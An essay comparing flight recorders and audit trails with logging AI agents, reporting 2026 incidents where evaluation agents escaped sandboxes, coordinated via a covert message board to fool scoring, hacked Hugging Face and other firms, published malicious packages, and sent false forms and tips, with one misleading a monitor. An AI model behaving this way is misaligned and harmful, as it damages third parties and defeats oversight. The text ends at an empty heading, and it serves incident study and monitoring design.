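# Where flight-recorder and audit-trail comparisons fail for AI agents

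## What do flight recorders and audit trails assume?

A flight recorder is a protected device that stores an aircraft's recent instrument data and cockpit sound so that investigators can work out what happened on board. An audit trail is a dated record of who did what, such as a bank's record of payments, which an organisation keeps so that someone else can check it against other records. People who write about AI policy, and lately engineers too, have used both as templates for recording what AI agents do. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. If an agent deletes the wrong files or pays the wrong person, the owner of the files or the money will want to know what it did and why, and a "black box" seems a natural place to look.

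Flight recorders and audit trails have worked well for decades, but much of their usefulness comes from what lawmakers, airlines and banks built around them.

### The two recorders on an airliner

Large commercial aircraft carry a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, an explainer from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The flight data recorder samples the aircraft's instruments and controls. On a newly built aircraft it must record at least 88 parameters, and some models can record more than 1,000 others, including smoke alarms. *Annex 6* (2022), the operating standards of the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, sets a slightly lower international minimum of 78 parameters for most aircraft certificated since 2005 and 82 for designs submitted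 for approval from 2023.

In the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, *§ 121.344 Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* lists the data a recorder must capture, starting with time, altitude, airspeed and heading. It lists the force or movement a pilot applies to a control separately from the position of the wing or tail surface that the control moves. With both, an investigator can distinguish a pilot who never pulled back from an aircraft that failed to respond. US and international rules require the recorder to keep at least the last 25 hours of data.

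The second unit, the cockpit voice recorder, picks up radio traffic, the crew's conversation and cockpit noise through a microphone that usually sits overhead between the pilots. Investigators can often use engine sound, warnings and clicks to determine engine speed or when the landing gear came down. Once the recorder's memory is full, new sound replaces the oldest.

The loop on the first voice recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes, and for years the US minimum was two hours. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration or FAA (2026), raised it to 25 hours for newly built aircraft in a rule of 2 February 2026. The requirement covers airliners built since 16 May 2025, while makers of smaller aircraft have until 2027 or 2029 to comply. Airliners already in service must have the longer recorder by 16 May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour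 Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators from August 2026. ICAO's standard has been 25 hours for aircraft over 27,000 kg certificated from 1 January 2022, and two hours for the rest. The UK CAA's *CAT.IDE.A.185 Cockpit voice recorder* has the same dates and weights.

A run of lost recordings prompted the change. In July 2017 controllers at San Francisco cleared an Air Canada Airbus to land, and the crew lined up with a taxiway beside the runway, where other airliners were standing. The Airbus descended to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft before it began to climb. Nobody was hurt, but it was a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm. The NTSB learned of it 46 hours later, and by then the voice recorder had long since overwritten the approach. Investigators still found several serious safety issues, but they had no direct evidence of what the two pilots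 saw, said or decided. The NTSB listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and by January 2024 it had encountered at least 14 more. Extra memory is also cheap, as the FAA puts the added cost of a 25-hour unit at no more than about $5,209.

Longer recording loops have not solved the problem of preserving cockpit audio. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the FAA issued a safety alert on the problem in July 2026 because the recording from Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 was lost.

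Engineers build flight recorders to survive crashes that destroy the aircraft. By the NTSB's figures, the recorders can withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds, a fire of 1,100 °C for half an hour, and the water pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet. They usually sit in the tail, the part of the aircraft most likely to survive, and carry a beacon that starts to ping under water. Colbert's *Flight recorders* describes a steel housing, insulation and a thermal block around the memory chip, and bright orange paint.

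Protecting the recording from the crew is simpler. In Britain, the voice recorder on any aircraft certificated since April 1998 must start automatically before the aircraft moves under its own power. ICAO forbids switching recorders off in flight. After an accident or incident, they must be switched off when the flight ends and stay off until investigators have decided what to do with them. Pilots can therefore stop a recorder, and after a minor incident investigators rely on them to do so before new audio records over the evidence. Pilots can also choose their words knowing they are being recorded, but they cannot edit speech or airspeed data already in the recorder's memory.

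### From recording to explanation

For most of a flight recorder's life nobody listens to it, although airlines routinely study flight data even without a crash. An investigation begins with a trigger event, such as a crash, that makes it visible to everyone that an investigation is needed and which records to secure. US law defines these events closely. Under the eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, an accident is an occurrence between boarding and disembarking in which someone dies or suffers serious injury, or the aircraft takes substantial damage. The operator must immediately notify the NTSB of any accident and of certain lesser events, including an in-flight fire, a failure of the flight controls, and an airliner landing on a taxiway. From then on the operator must preserve the recordings, along with maintenance papers and internal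 memoranda, until the NTSB takes custody or releases them.

Specialists at the NTSB's laboratory in Washington extract the data. A committee then listens to the cockpit sound and writes a transcript. Its members usually come from the NTSB, the FAA, the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union, so people with opposed interests in the outcome hear the same tape. They use air traffic control recordings, which carry their own time codes, to help determine when each remark was made. The NTSB can also use the data recorder to animate the flight.

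For example, on 6 September 2026 a Boeing 767 cargo aircraft ran off the runway at Miami, and three days later NTSB (2026) published a preliminary timeline. The voice recorder had kept a little over two hours of sound, and the data recorder had kept about 54 hours of data on more than 400 parameters. At 1 minute 42 seconds before the sound ends, one pilot calls for more flap and the other cautions that they are too fast. The second pilot keeps commenting on the speed but gets no consistent answer. Automatic warnings about the rate of descent follow. The data show the nose and right main gear touching down at 158 knots and the left main gear 11 seconds later at 134 knots. The crew release the brakes and push the throttles forward to take off again, but abandon the attempt after about four seconds. The last recorded speed is 65 knots, and there is no sign that anyone deployed the speed brakes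 or thrust reversers.

Neither recorder could have supplied that account alone. The sound is evidence that a pilot knew about the speed, and the data show what the aircraft did. Combining them takes work, because the NTSB had not yet precisely synchronised the two clocks. The timeline also doesn't explain why the warnings about speed got no steady reply. Investigators usually establish that kind of thing from interviews, training records and the wreckage. The NTSB calls the recorders one of many tools.

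Pilots accept cockpit voice recording on the condition that its use is restricted. Congress has barred the NTSB from releasing any cockpit audio, and the law controls when the Board may publish a written transcript. When the FAA proposed 25-hour recording, 37 of the 114 submissions raised privacy. Unions feared leaks, discipline and prosecution, and some commenters warned that crews who expect an employer to listen would speak less freely, which is a hazard. The FAA answered that its regulations forbid it to use the recordings for fines or action against a pilot's licence, but conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back. The recorder therefore depends to some degree on crews speaking candidly, which in turn depends on rules about who may listen.

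### One bank payment

Audit trails are reliable for a different reason than flight recorders. Suppose Maria Keller wires $5,000 to a roofing firm that uses another bank. Because the sum is $3,000 or more, the eCFR's *§ 1020.410 Records to be made and retained by banks* requires her bank to collect and keep certain facts, including her name and address, the amount and the date. Her bank must also send most of those facts with the payment. FinCEN, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, lists the required items as the customer's name, address and account number, the sending bank's identity, the amount, the date and the identity of the recipient's financial institution.

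Each item on that list is a fixed field with one correct value, so a clerk can check it without considering what Keller was thinking. The people are also identified, because banks open accounts for named customers and staff release payments under their own logins.

The roofer's bank also keeps a record. A joint FinCEN and Federal Reserve rule requires each domestic institution involved in a wire transfer to collect and retain information suited to its part in the transaction. If a dishonest employee at Keller's bank later changes $5,000 to $500, the entry won't match the other bank's books, the roofer's balance or Keller's own statement. The ledger doesn't need a flight recorder's steel case, because the counterparty has its own copy and its own reasons to get the figure right.

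### An agent and its transcript

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the parts of an agent besides the model. A system prompt gives standing instructions that apply to every use. Scaffolding is ordinary code that assembles what the model reads, passes its requests to other software and brings back the answers. Tools, such as a browser, a programming environment or a bank account, let the agent affect things outside itself. Before acting, the model commonly produces written reasoning about what to do next, which engineers call the chain of thought.

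An action (engineers say "tool call") is a step in which the agent affects or queries something outside itself, such as running a command or sending a message. A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to finish. A transcript is the stored record of a run, containing the instructions, the written reasoning, the actions and their results.

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to handle returns. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The model provider is the company that makes and serves the underlying model. The agent's standing instructions allow refunds of up to $300 once a returned item has arrived. An employee types, "Refund order 4417 if the chair is back, and let the customer know." The rest of the transcript might look like this.

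| Step | Written reasoning | Action | Result returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the order details first. | Look up order 4417 | One chair, $240, paid by card |
| 2 | Check whether the warehouse has it. | Query the warehouse system | Error: no answer after 30 seconds |
| 3 | The carrier may know. | Open the carrier's tracking page | Parcel delivered to warehouse, 9 March |
| 4 | That counts as arrived, and $240 is under the limit. | Send a $240 refund to the payment system | Accepted, with a reference number |
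| 5 | Now tell the customer. | Send an email | Sent |
| 6 | The task is finished. | Report to staff: item returned, refund issued | Run ends |

The aviation comparison is appealing here because the last two columns resemble the data recorder's parameters, and the written reasoning takes the place of the pilots' conversation.

Now suppose the parcel turns out to have been empty. The transcript shows that the agent took a tracking page as proof of the return and never confirmed it with the warehouse. An investigator would need other records to learn why the warehouse system failed to answer, whether the shop ever said what counts as arrival, and whether something in the model's training made it likely to finish the job on weak evidence.

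### Who wants a recorder for AI

Ezell and colleagues' framework sorts the causes of an agent's failure into system factors, such as training data or scaffolding; contextual factors, such as a vague task or a broken tool; and cognitive errors, where the agent misreads, misunderstands or decides badly. To test for these causes, they argue, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. They want incident reports to include more of this information than they do now, and developers and deployers to keep the rest and give it to investigators on request.

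They object that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and published material, so they usually lack the agent's chain of thought, its browsing history and whatever else a company considers sensitive. In one of their cases, security testers attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by planting instructions in an email, and extracted a user's private information. An outsider can learn that the attack worked, but finding out how the agent came to follow instructions in a stranger's email requires the text the agent was given and, if the developer will share it, the reasoning it wrote.

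Some causes do not appear in any log of a run. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could only hypothesize that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. Ezell and colleagues are therefore right to ask for documentation and access as well as logs, which is asking for more than a recorder.

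The best-known use of the comparison is looser. Dewey Murdick, then head of a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, called for a "flight data recorder" for AI systems in their Fortune commentary, *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation* (2025). They admire the way airlines learn from one another's failures, and think a similar habit would spare AI companies costly mistakes and give the public a reason for trust. Their actual proposals are a national AI literacy programme and an incident reporting system, with mandatory reports for high-risk incidents and a confidential, non-punitive channel for everything else. They do not specify what the recorder would record, or for how long. Many of the harms they mention, such as deepfake scams, come from people misusing AI rather than from an agent going wrong in its work.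 The commentary is best read as an argument for adopting aviation's reporting culture, which the black box symbolises.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source "black-box recorder" for agents. The paper first identifies three problems with ordinary logs: people can alter them, they cover only what a programmer chose to log, and nobody can replay them. "A log anyone can edit is not evidence," Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes. After an incident, he says, people want to know exactly what the agent did, whether they can trust the record, whether they can inspect or reproduce the run later, and what changed and what else it affected.

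His answer is a "Run Capsule", a folder of plain files for each run. The software fills it by intercepting the traffic between the agent and outside services, so it records what the agent sent rather than a summary by the agent's own framework. It then seals the folder with a digital signature, a timestamp and an entry in a log that accepts only additions. An auditor receives a signed export.

Two of Seyedkazemi Ardebili's design choices matter for the comparison. By default, the recorder never blocks the agent's work, even if recording fails, so a run can finish with part of its record missing. He also states that NovaFabric is not a monitoring or alerting product. It preserves runs, but somebody else has to notice when one needs examining. The report presents no new experiments, so it is evidence that an engineer can build such a recorder, but little evidence of how one performs in a real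 inquiry.

### Six conditions

The San Francisco near miss helps show what the older devices depend on. The Airbus's voice recorder worked as designed, but the recording was lost because the device kept only two hours of audio. That limit assumes somebody will raise the alarm within two hours, which is certain after a crash but not after a near miss. The duty to preserve a recorder is likewise useful only if the law identifies who holds that duty, and even a perfect recording achieves little without an investigator who has the right to read it.

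Six conditions of this sort lie behind the success of flight recorders, and banks meet several of them by other means.

| Condition | What it requires | How the older devices meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded record | The record covers one activity with a clear start and end, and people can go through all of it. | One aircraft makes one flight at a time, and the recorders keep a set number of hours. A payment has a handful of fixed fields. |
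| A trigger event | A visible event tells everyone that an investigation is needed and which records to secure. | A crash does this. So does any event on the legal list that operators must report at once. |
| A recorder its subject cannot write to | Those whose conduct is on record cannot change what the record holds. | Pilots can cut the power but cannot edit stored sound or data. A bank's staff cannot reach the other bank's copy. |
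| A sequence that investigators can reconstruct | They can put events in order and work out what led to what. | Both recorders keep time, and air traffic control tapes give an outside clock. |
| An identifiable operator who holds the evidence | One known organisation has the records and a duty to keep them. | The aircraft's operator preserves everything until the NTSB takes custody. Each bank answers for its own books. |
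| A standing investigator | A permanent body, independent of the companies involved, has legal power to investigate accidents. | In the United States the NTSB does this for aviation. |

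## What starts an investigation when nothing crashes?

A crash helps investigators use a flight recorder in three ways. People learn of the failure quickly, because controllers and families start asking within minutes when an airliner doesn't arrive. Investigators also know when it happened, so they know which part of a 25-hour recording to play first. Finally, the crash usually cuts the recorder's power, which stops new sound from replacing the old. None of this happened in the Air Canada near miss at San Francisco, so the cockpit sound was lost.

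AI agents can do harm without anything like a crash. When the furniture shop's agent paid a refund for an empty parcel, the run ended normally, and the shop might notice the loss only at the next stocktake. Ordinary software tends to leave an error message when it breaks down. In this run, the only error was that the warehouse system didn't respond, which had no visible connection to the loss, and the step that cost the shop $240 was marked "accepted".

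### Harm that looks like ordinary work

In a similar case, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a model under test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas to the US State Department. It sent one in May and 19 in August, through the public form on the department's website. An official told the reporters that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems. Because anyone can fill in the form, there was no break-in to detect.

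On 18 July a Claude model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026), which is how a real witness might begin. The tip went to a spam folder, according to Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026). The filter may have saved a detective a wasted day, but it also hid the tip from the people best placed to complain about it.

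Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of misbehaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company judges that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer. That seems fair as a measure of damage, but these cases may be harder to detect than a break-in, because security teams have tools for spotting intruders and few for spotting a plausible form submission.

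### Ten weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives the most detailed account of missed triggers. The company published it after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from the rest of the network. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal package store, a server that supplies copies of software packages. Many agents shared a login to the store, so one agent could read what another had left there.

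The earliest file OpenAI has found from an agent dates from 20 April. The first message came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database it couldn't reach. It left a note for any agent elsewhere that might have it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI could later date the first note to the minute, but it doesn't describe any staff noticing the exchange at the time.

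Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw that agents were using the message board and were on the internet without permission. The agents had got online by exploiting a flaw in the package store, partly with information from the board. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew the two essential facts more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI describes no response to what the team saw, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists it among the signals the company missed or failed to act on.

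A month later the agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. On 26 June some of them gained administrator rights over the package store. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the store as an improvised message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop, and it continued.

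The data existed, a tool flagged it, and people read it and understood the mechanics, so missing records cannot explain that decision. They lacked a reason to treat it as an emergency. An evaluation that tells agents to attack software produces alarming traffic even when it goes well, which may be why this traffic did not seem alarming enough.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use knocked the package store offline, which was the closest the incident came to a crash. An alert followed on 5 July. Responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with unauthorised add-ons that could run commands. They took the server down, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. Like a crash, the outage drew attention, gave investigators a time to work back from and led responders to save the evidence.

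The outage inquiry was about a compromised server, however. OpenAI closed the flaws it had found, told the store's developer about the vulnerability on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days before the inquiry began, but the information had not reached those leaders.

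On 8 July agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt store and started a new board, this time putting their messages in folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They wanted to fool the program that would score their work and thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how that program worked.

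The intrusion ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July and involved about 700 agents. They had found working Hugging Face logins that users had left exposed online. They used these logins, along with flaws in how the platform processed datasets, to run their own commands on 41 of its production servers and copy four private code repositories. OpenAI's systems held the agents' transcripts and the message board throughout, but the company monitored written reasoning mainly in internal coding agents, and nobody there yet knew about the attack.

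Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected it earlier that week, when a system that uses a language model to sort security signals connected several of them. Hugging Face reconstructed what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events in the attacker's activity. It concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know which model was involved or who was running it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

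On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package store. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company saw no connection with Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors.

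OpenAI made the link on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved to an outside storage account. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The match confirmed a connection that neither company had established from its own records. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

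OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The dates for May and most of June come only from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues worked at its offices and read transcripts, but they focused on 7 to 13 July and did not set out to check the company's report.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found three intrusions, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding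 with the outside firm that built the exercises.

In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's web domain. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it during the hour or so it was available, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third intrusion, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

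The earliest of these intrusions dates from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected anything. PyPI's security system had automatically removed the package, but the removal did not lead Anthropic to the run that caused it.

A fourth intrusion took longer to find. In a September assessment, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January 2026. The automated July search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate the first three intrusions.

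SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model accidentally disabled the machine it was supposed to attack, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to quit, but a flaw in the set-up prevented it. It then reached the internet, used a stored password to gain administrator access to an outside system, altered account settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its computing budget, which is also how a harmless run on a hard problem can end.

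The table compares these delays.

| Event | When it happened | Who discovered it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' message board at OpenAI | From 12 May | An OpenAI team saw it around 26 May. Responders identified it again on 27 June. | 2 weeks to the first sighting |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected it by 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. | Up to 5 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI |
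| Earliest of Anthropic's first three intrusions | April | Anthropic, 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 intrusion | January | Anthropic, August | 6 to 8 months |
| First visa application | May | Anthropic, late September | About 4 to 5 months |
| Other 19 visa applications | August | Anthropic, late September | 3 to 9 weeks |
| False murder tip | 18 July | Public by 9 October | Up to 12 weeks |

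These are only the cases somebody found, so the typical delay could be longer. They also come from two companies with unusually capable security staff and a strong reason to search, both of which a shop that rents an agent lacks.

### Six months of logs

A 25-hour recording loop would have overwritten the record of every event in the table before the company running the agent understood what had happened. Transcripts are stored files, so they last until somebody deletes them, rather than being overwritten automatically like cockpit audio. The question is therefore how long a company must keep them.

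Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, follow its performance after it goes on sale and monitor its operation. Unlike aviation rules, the Act lists the items to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance.

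Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The most important such law is data protection law, which requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

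These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Suppose that in January 2028 an employer's recruiting agent rejects Daniel Roth because it misreads a year of parental leave as a dismissal. The employer tells him only that it chose someone else. In August, a former employee tells him that the agent turned away many parents. If the employer deleted its January logs in July, it can say that it kept them for the six-month minimum. Roth's lawyer can answer that six months was never an "appropriate" period for a hiring system, because discrimination tends to emerge slowly. The lawyer may well win that argument, but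 that would not restore the logs. The remaining records would be the rejection email and whatever the agent wrote into other systems.

Anthropic's January intrusion shows that an investigation may need records more than six months old. Even if the intrusion happened on the last day of January, six months had passed by the start of August. Anthropic could investigate because it had kept the transcripts for longer. The Act would not have required this, since it largely exempts testing done before a system goes on the market. Most commercial agents, including one that issues refunds for furniture, also fall outside the Act's logging rules.

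US rules require banks to keep payment records for longer, five years, which is easier when a record has only a handful of fields. An agent's full transcript is bulkier and may contain a customer's medical history or an employee's complaints about a manager, so keeping every transcript for five years would create its own hazard. A deployer could instead keep a short list of the agent's outside actions (what it sent, to whom and when) for years, and delete the full text sooner unless someone has flagged the run. Roth's lawyer would then at least know which decisions the agent made, though not what it had read before making them.

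Once authorities know of a failure, they can order a company to stop deleting records. According to Axios, several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents after the Hugging Face incident. Such a request protects only the records that still exist when the company receives it.

### How aviation finds trouble without a crash

Someone who favours the black-box comparison can fairly reply that airlines don't wait for crashes either. For decades, aviation has had two systems for finding problems on flights that landed safely.

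The first is flight data monitoring. Many airliners carry a second recorder that stores much the same data as the protected one but is easier to unload, and the airline routinely copies its contents. Software then checks every flight against set limits. It might flag an aircraft that was still descending at more than 1,000 feet a minute close to the ground, or one that crossed the runway threshold too fast. An analyst checks whether the event was real or the result of a faulty sensor. If the airline wants to know what the crew were thinking, a gatekeeper, often a pilot chosen by the union, can contact them without giving their names to management. The larger benefit comes from combining data from many flights. Forty steep approaches at the same airport, for example, suggest a badly designed procedure rather than one pilot's mistake.

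ICAO requires such programmes for operators of aircraft above 27,000 kg and says they must not be punitive. In the United States they are voluntary, and the FAA promises not to use the data against pilots except for crimes or deliberate wrongdoing.

The second system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, collects information that instruments miss. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no channel carried the warning to TWA. The FAA and NASA set up the reporting system in 1976 in response to this kind of failure.

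A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake can send a confidential report to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. Its analysts, who have aviation experience, may call the reporter with questions, then strip out the names and add the report to a public database. They also warn whoever can fix an urgent hazard. In return, the FAA will generally waive the fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation that involved no crime or accident, if the person files within ten days. NASA therefore learns about errors that only the person who made them could have described.

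### Signals that could do a crash's work

Flight data monitoring depends on knowing what a normal flight looks like. Agents have no equivalent of a standard approach to a runway, because one run may fix a spreadsheet and the next may book a hotel. A limit on the number of actions or the size of a payment would catch some failures but miss the visa forms.

Deployers can set better limits at boundaries, by specifying which outside systems an agent may contact and which logins it may use. They can then review any attempt to exceed those limits, even one that fails. Since the incident, OpenAI has been writing similar escalation rules that cover attempts to get round restrictions, unauthorised coordination between agents and the bypassing of other organisations' security controls. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that an agent has no legitimate reason to touch, so any contact with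 one is a warning.

Some of the signals in OpenAI's data would have appeared before an agent breached any boundary. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A long run on an unsolved task is like a fast, steep landing approach, in that it often ends harmlessly but is worth checking. Another possible signal is an attempt to abandon the task, which the model in the January intrusion made before it broke into anything. When an agent asks to stop and cannot, the system should alert a person.

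Both companies have tested newer monitors against their own incidents. OpenAI says the system it now uses to watch agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in its cases. A separate monitor that reviews written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because it too accepted Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated. These results are encouraging, but the companies knew what they were looking for when they ran the tests, whereas an airline's software has to work on future flights, whose problems aren't known in advance.

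Someone also has to act on an alert, as 27 June showed. OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts is false. That rule would probably have stopped the evaluation in June, but it would also interrupt many harmless ones, and more of them if the monitors raise many false alarms. Crews and airlines accept a similar trade-off when a pilot breaks off a doubtful landing and goes around again.

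Confidential reporting carries over less neatly, because an agent has no licence or career to protect, though the people around it do. The team that saw the message board in May had spotted a hazard when nothing had yet gone badly wrong, much as United's pilots had in 1974. A channel for reporting such hazards, with dedicated staff to follow them up, would cost OpenAI very little. Outsiders need a channel too, because a police clerk who finds an odd tip in the spam folder has no obvious way to ask whether an AI company's test produced it.

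Incentives are more awkward for companies. Anthropic searched, found intrusions that at least two of the victims had missed, and reported them. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House announced that reporting was compulsory for every AI company and that it would not tolerate delay. The demand is understandable, since the State Department had gone months without knowing about the first false application. But a duty to report findings gives a company that hasn't searched no reason to start, and public anger at companies that have searched may discourage others from doing so. Aviation protects people who voluntarily report their mistakes partly for this reason.

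Even without that protection, one company's disclosure has already alerted another, which United's warning failed to do for TWA. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and by the next day had found three intrusions. A record of the oldest had been in its files since April.

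## Can anyone read billions of recorded actions?

An NTSB committee can listen to all of a two-hour cockpit recording and replay the difficult parts. A company that runs AI agents can rarely read all of its transcripts, so it has to store them, search for runs that might matter, and then understand what happened in each one.

Storage was mostly reliable in 2026. Anthropic still had the transcripts of all four of its intrusions, and OpenAI had those of nearly all the agents on the message board. Searching can also be quick when people know what to look for, and Anthropic found three intrusions within a day of starting. The first step to fail is understanding, as investigators have struggled to explain transcripts they had already found, even when there were only a handful.

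The closest thing to a public count of agent activity comes from Anthropic, which searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further intrusions. A transcript may hold one action or thousands. The run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI contained 1,881 actions. At an average of ten actions each, the transcripts would hold about 4.8 billion. The kinds of transcript Anthropic lists all come from its own testing and training, so its customers' agents would add to that total.

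### One harmful action in 10 million

Suppose a company's agents take a billion actions a day and one in 10 million does harm, so there are 100 harmful actions to find each day. The company's detector flags 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total in a day | 100 | 999,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | About 1 million |
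| Not flagged | 1 | About 999 million |

Only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If a reviewer needs a minute for each, the million alarms raised each day take nearly 17,000 hours to review, which is a full day's work for about 2,100 people. A detector that caught all 100 real cases would hardly help, because the false alarms would remain. For even half the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million. Screening healthy people for a rare disease has the same problem.

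People who see mostly false alarms also start to dismiss real ones. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic used automated monitors to look for training tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and a person had to judge each flag. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), problems began to arrive faster than staff could handle them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed flawed tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in training longer.

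A second detector can reduce the number of flagged actions that people have to read. If it had the same error rates as the first and checked only the flagged actions, it would leave about 1,000 false alarms and 98 real ones, which three people could read in a day. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. But a harmless action that looks suspicious to the first will often look suspicious to the second, and an agent whose written reasoning persuades one monitor that a harmful action is safe may well persuade another.

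A serious break-in takes many actions, so the detector has many chances to flag it. But long harmless runs collect flags too. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, a harmless run of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A company would do better to count the flags in each run and review the runs with the most flags first. This should work for an intrusion that lasts 30 hours, but it would do little to find a single false tip to the police.

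The company could instead audit records at random, without the detector. The chance that *n* random records include no harmful action is (1 − 1/10,000,000)ⁿ, so auditors would have to read about 30 million records for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a minute per record, 250 people would need a year to read them. On average, they would find three of that day's 100 harmful actions.

### Anthropic's two searches

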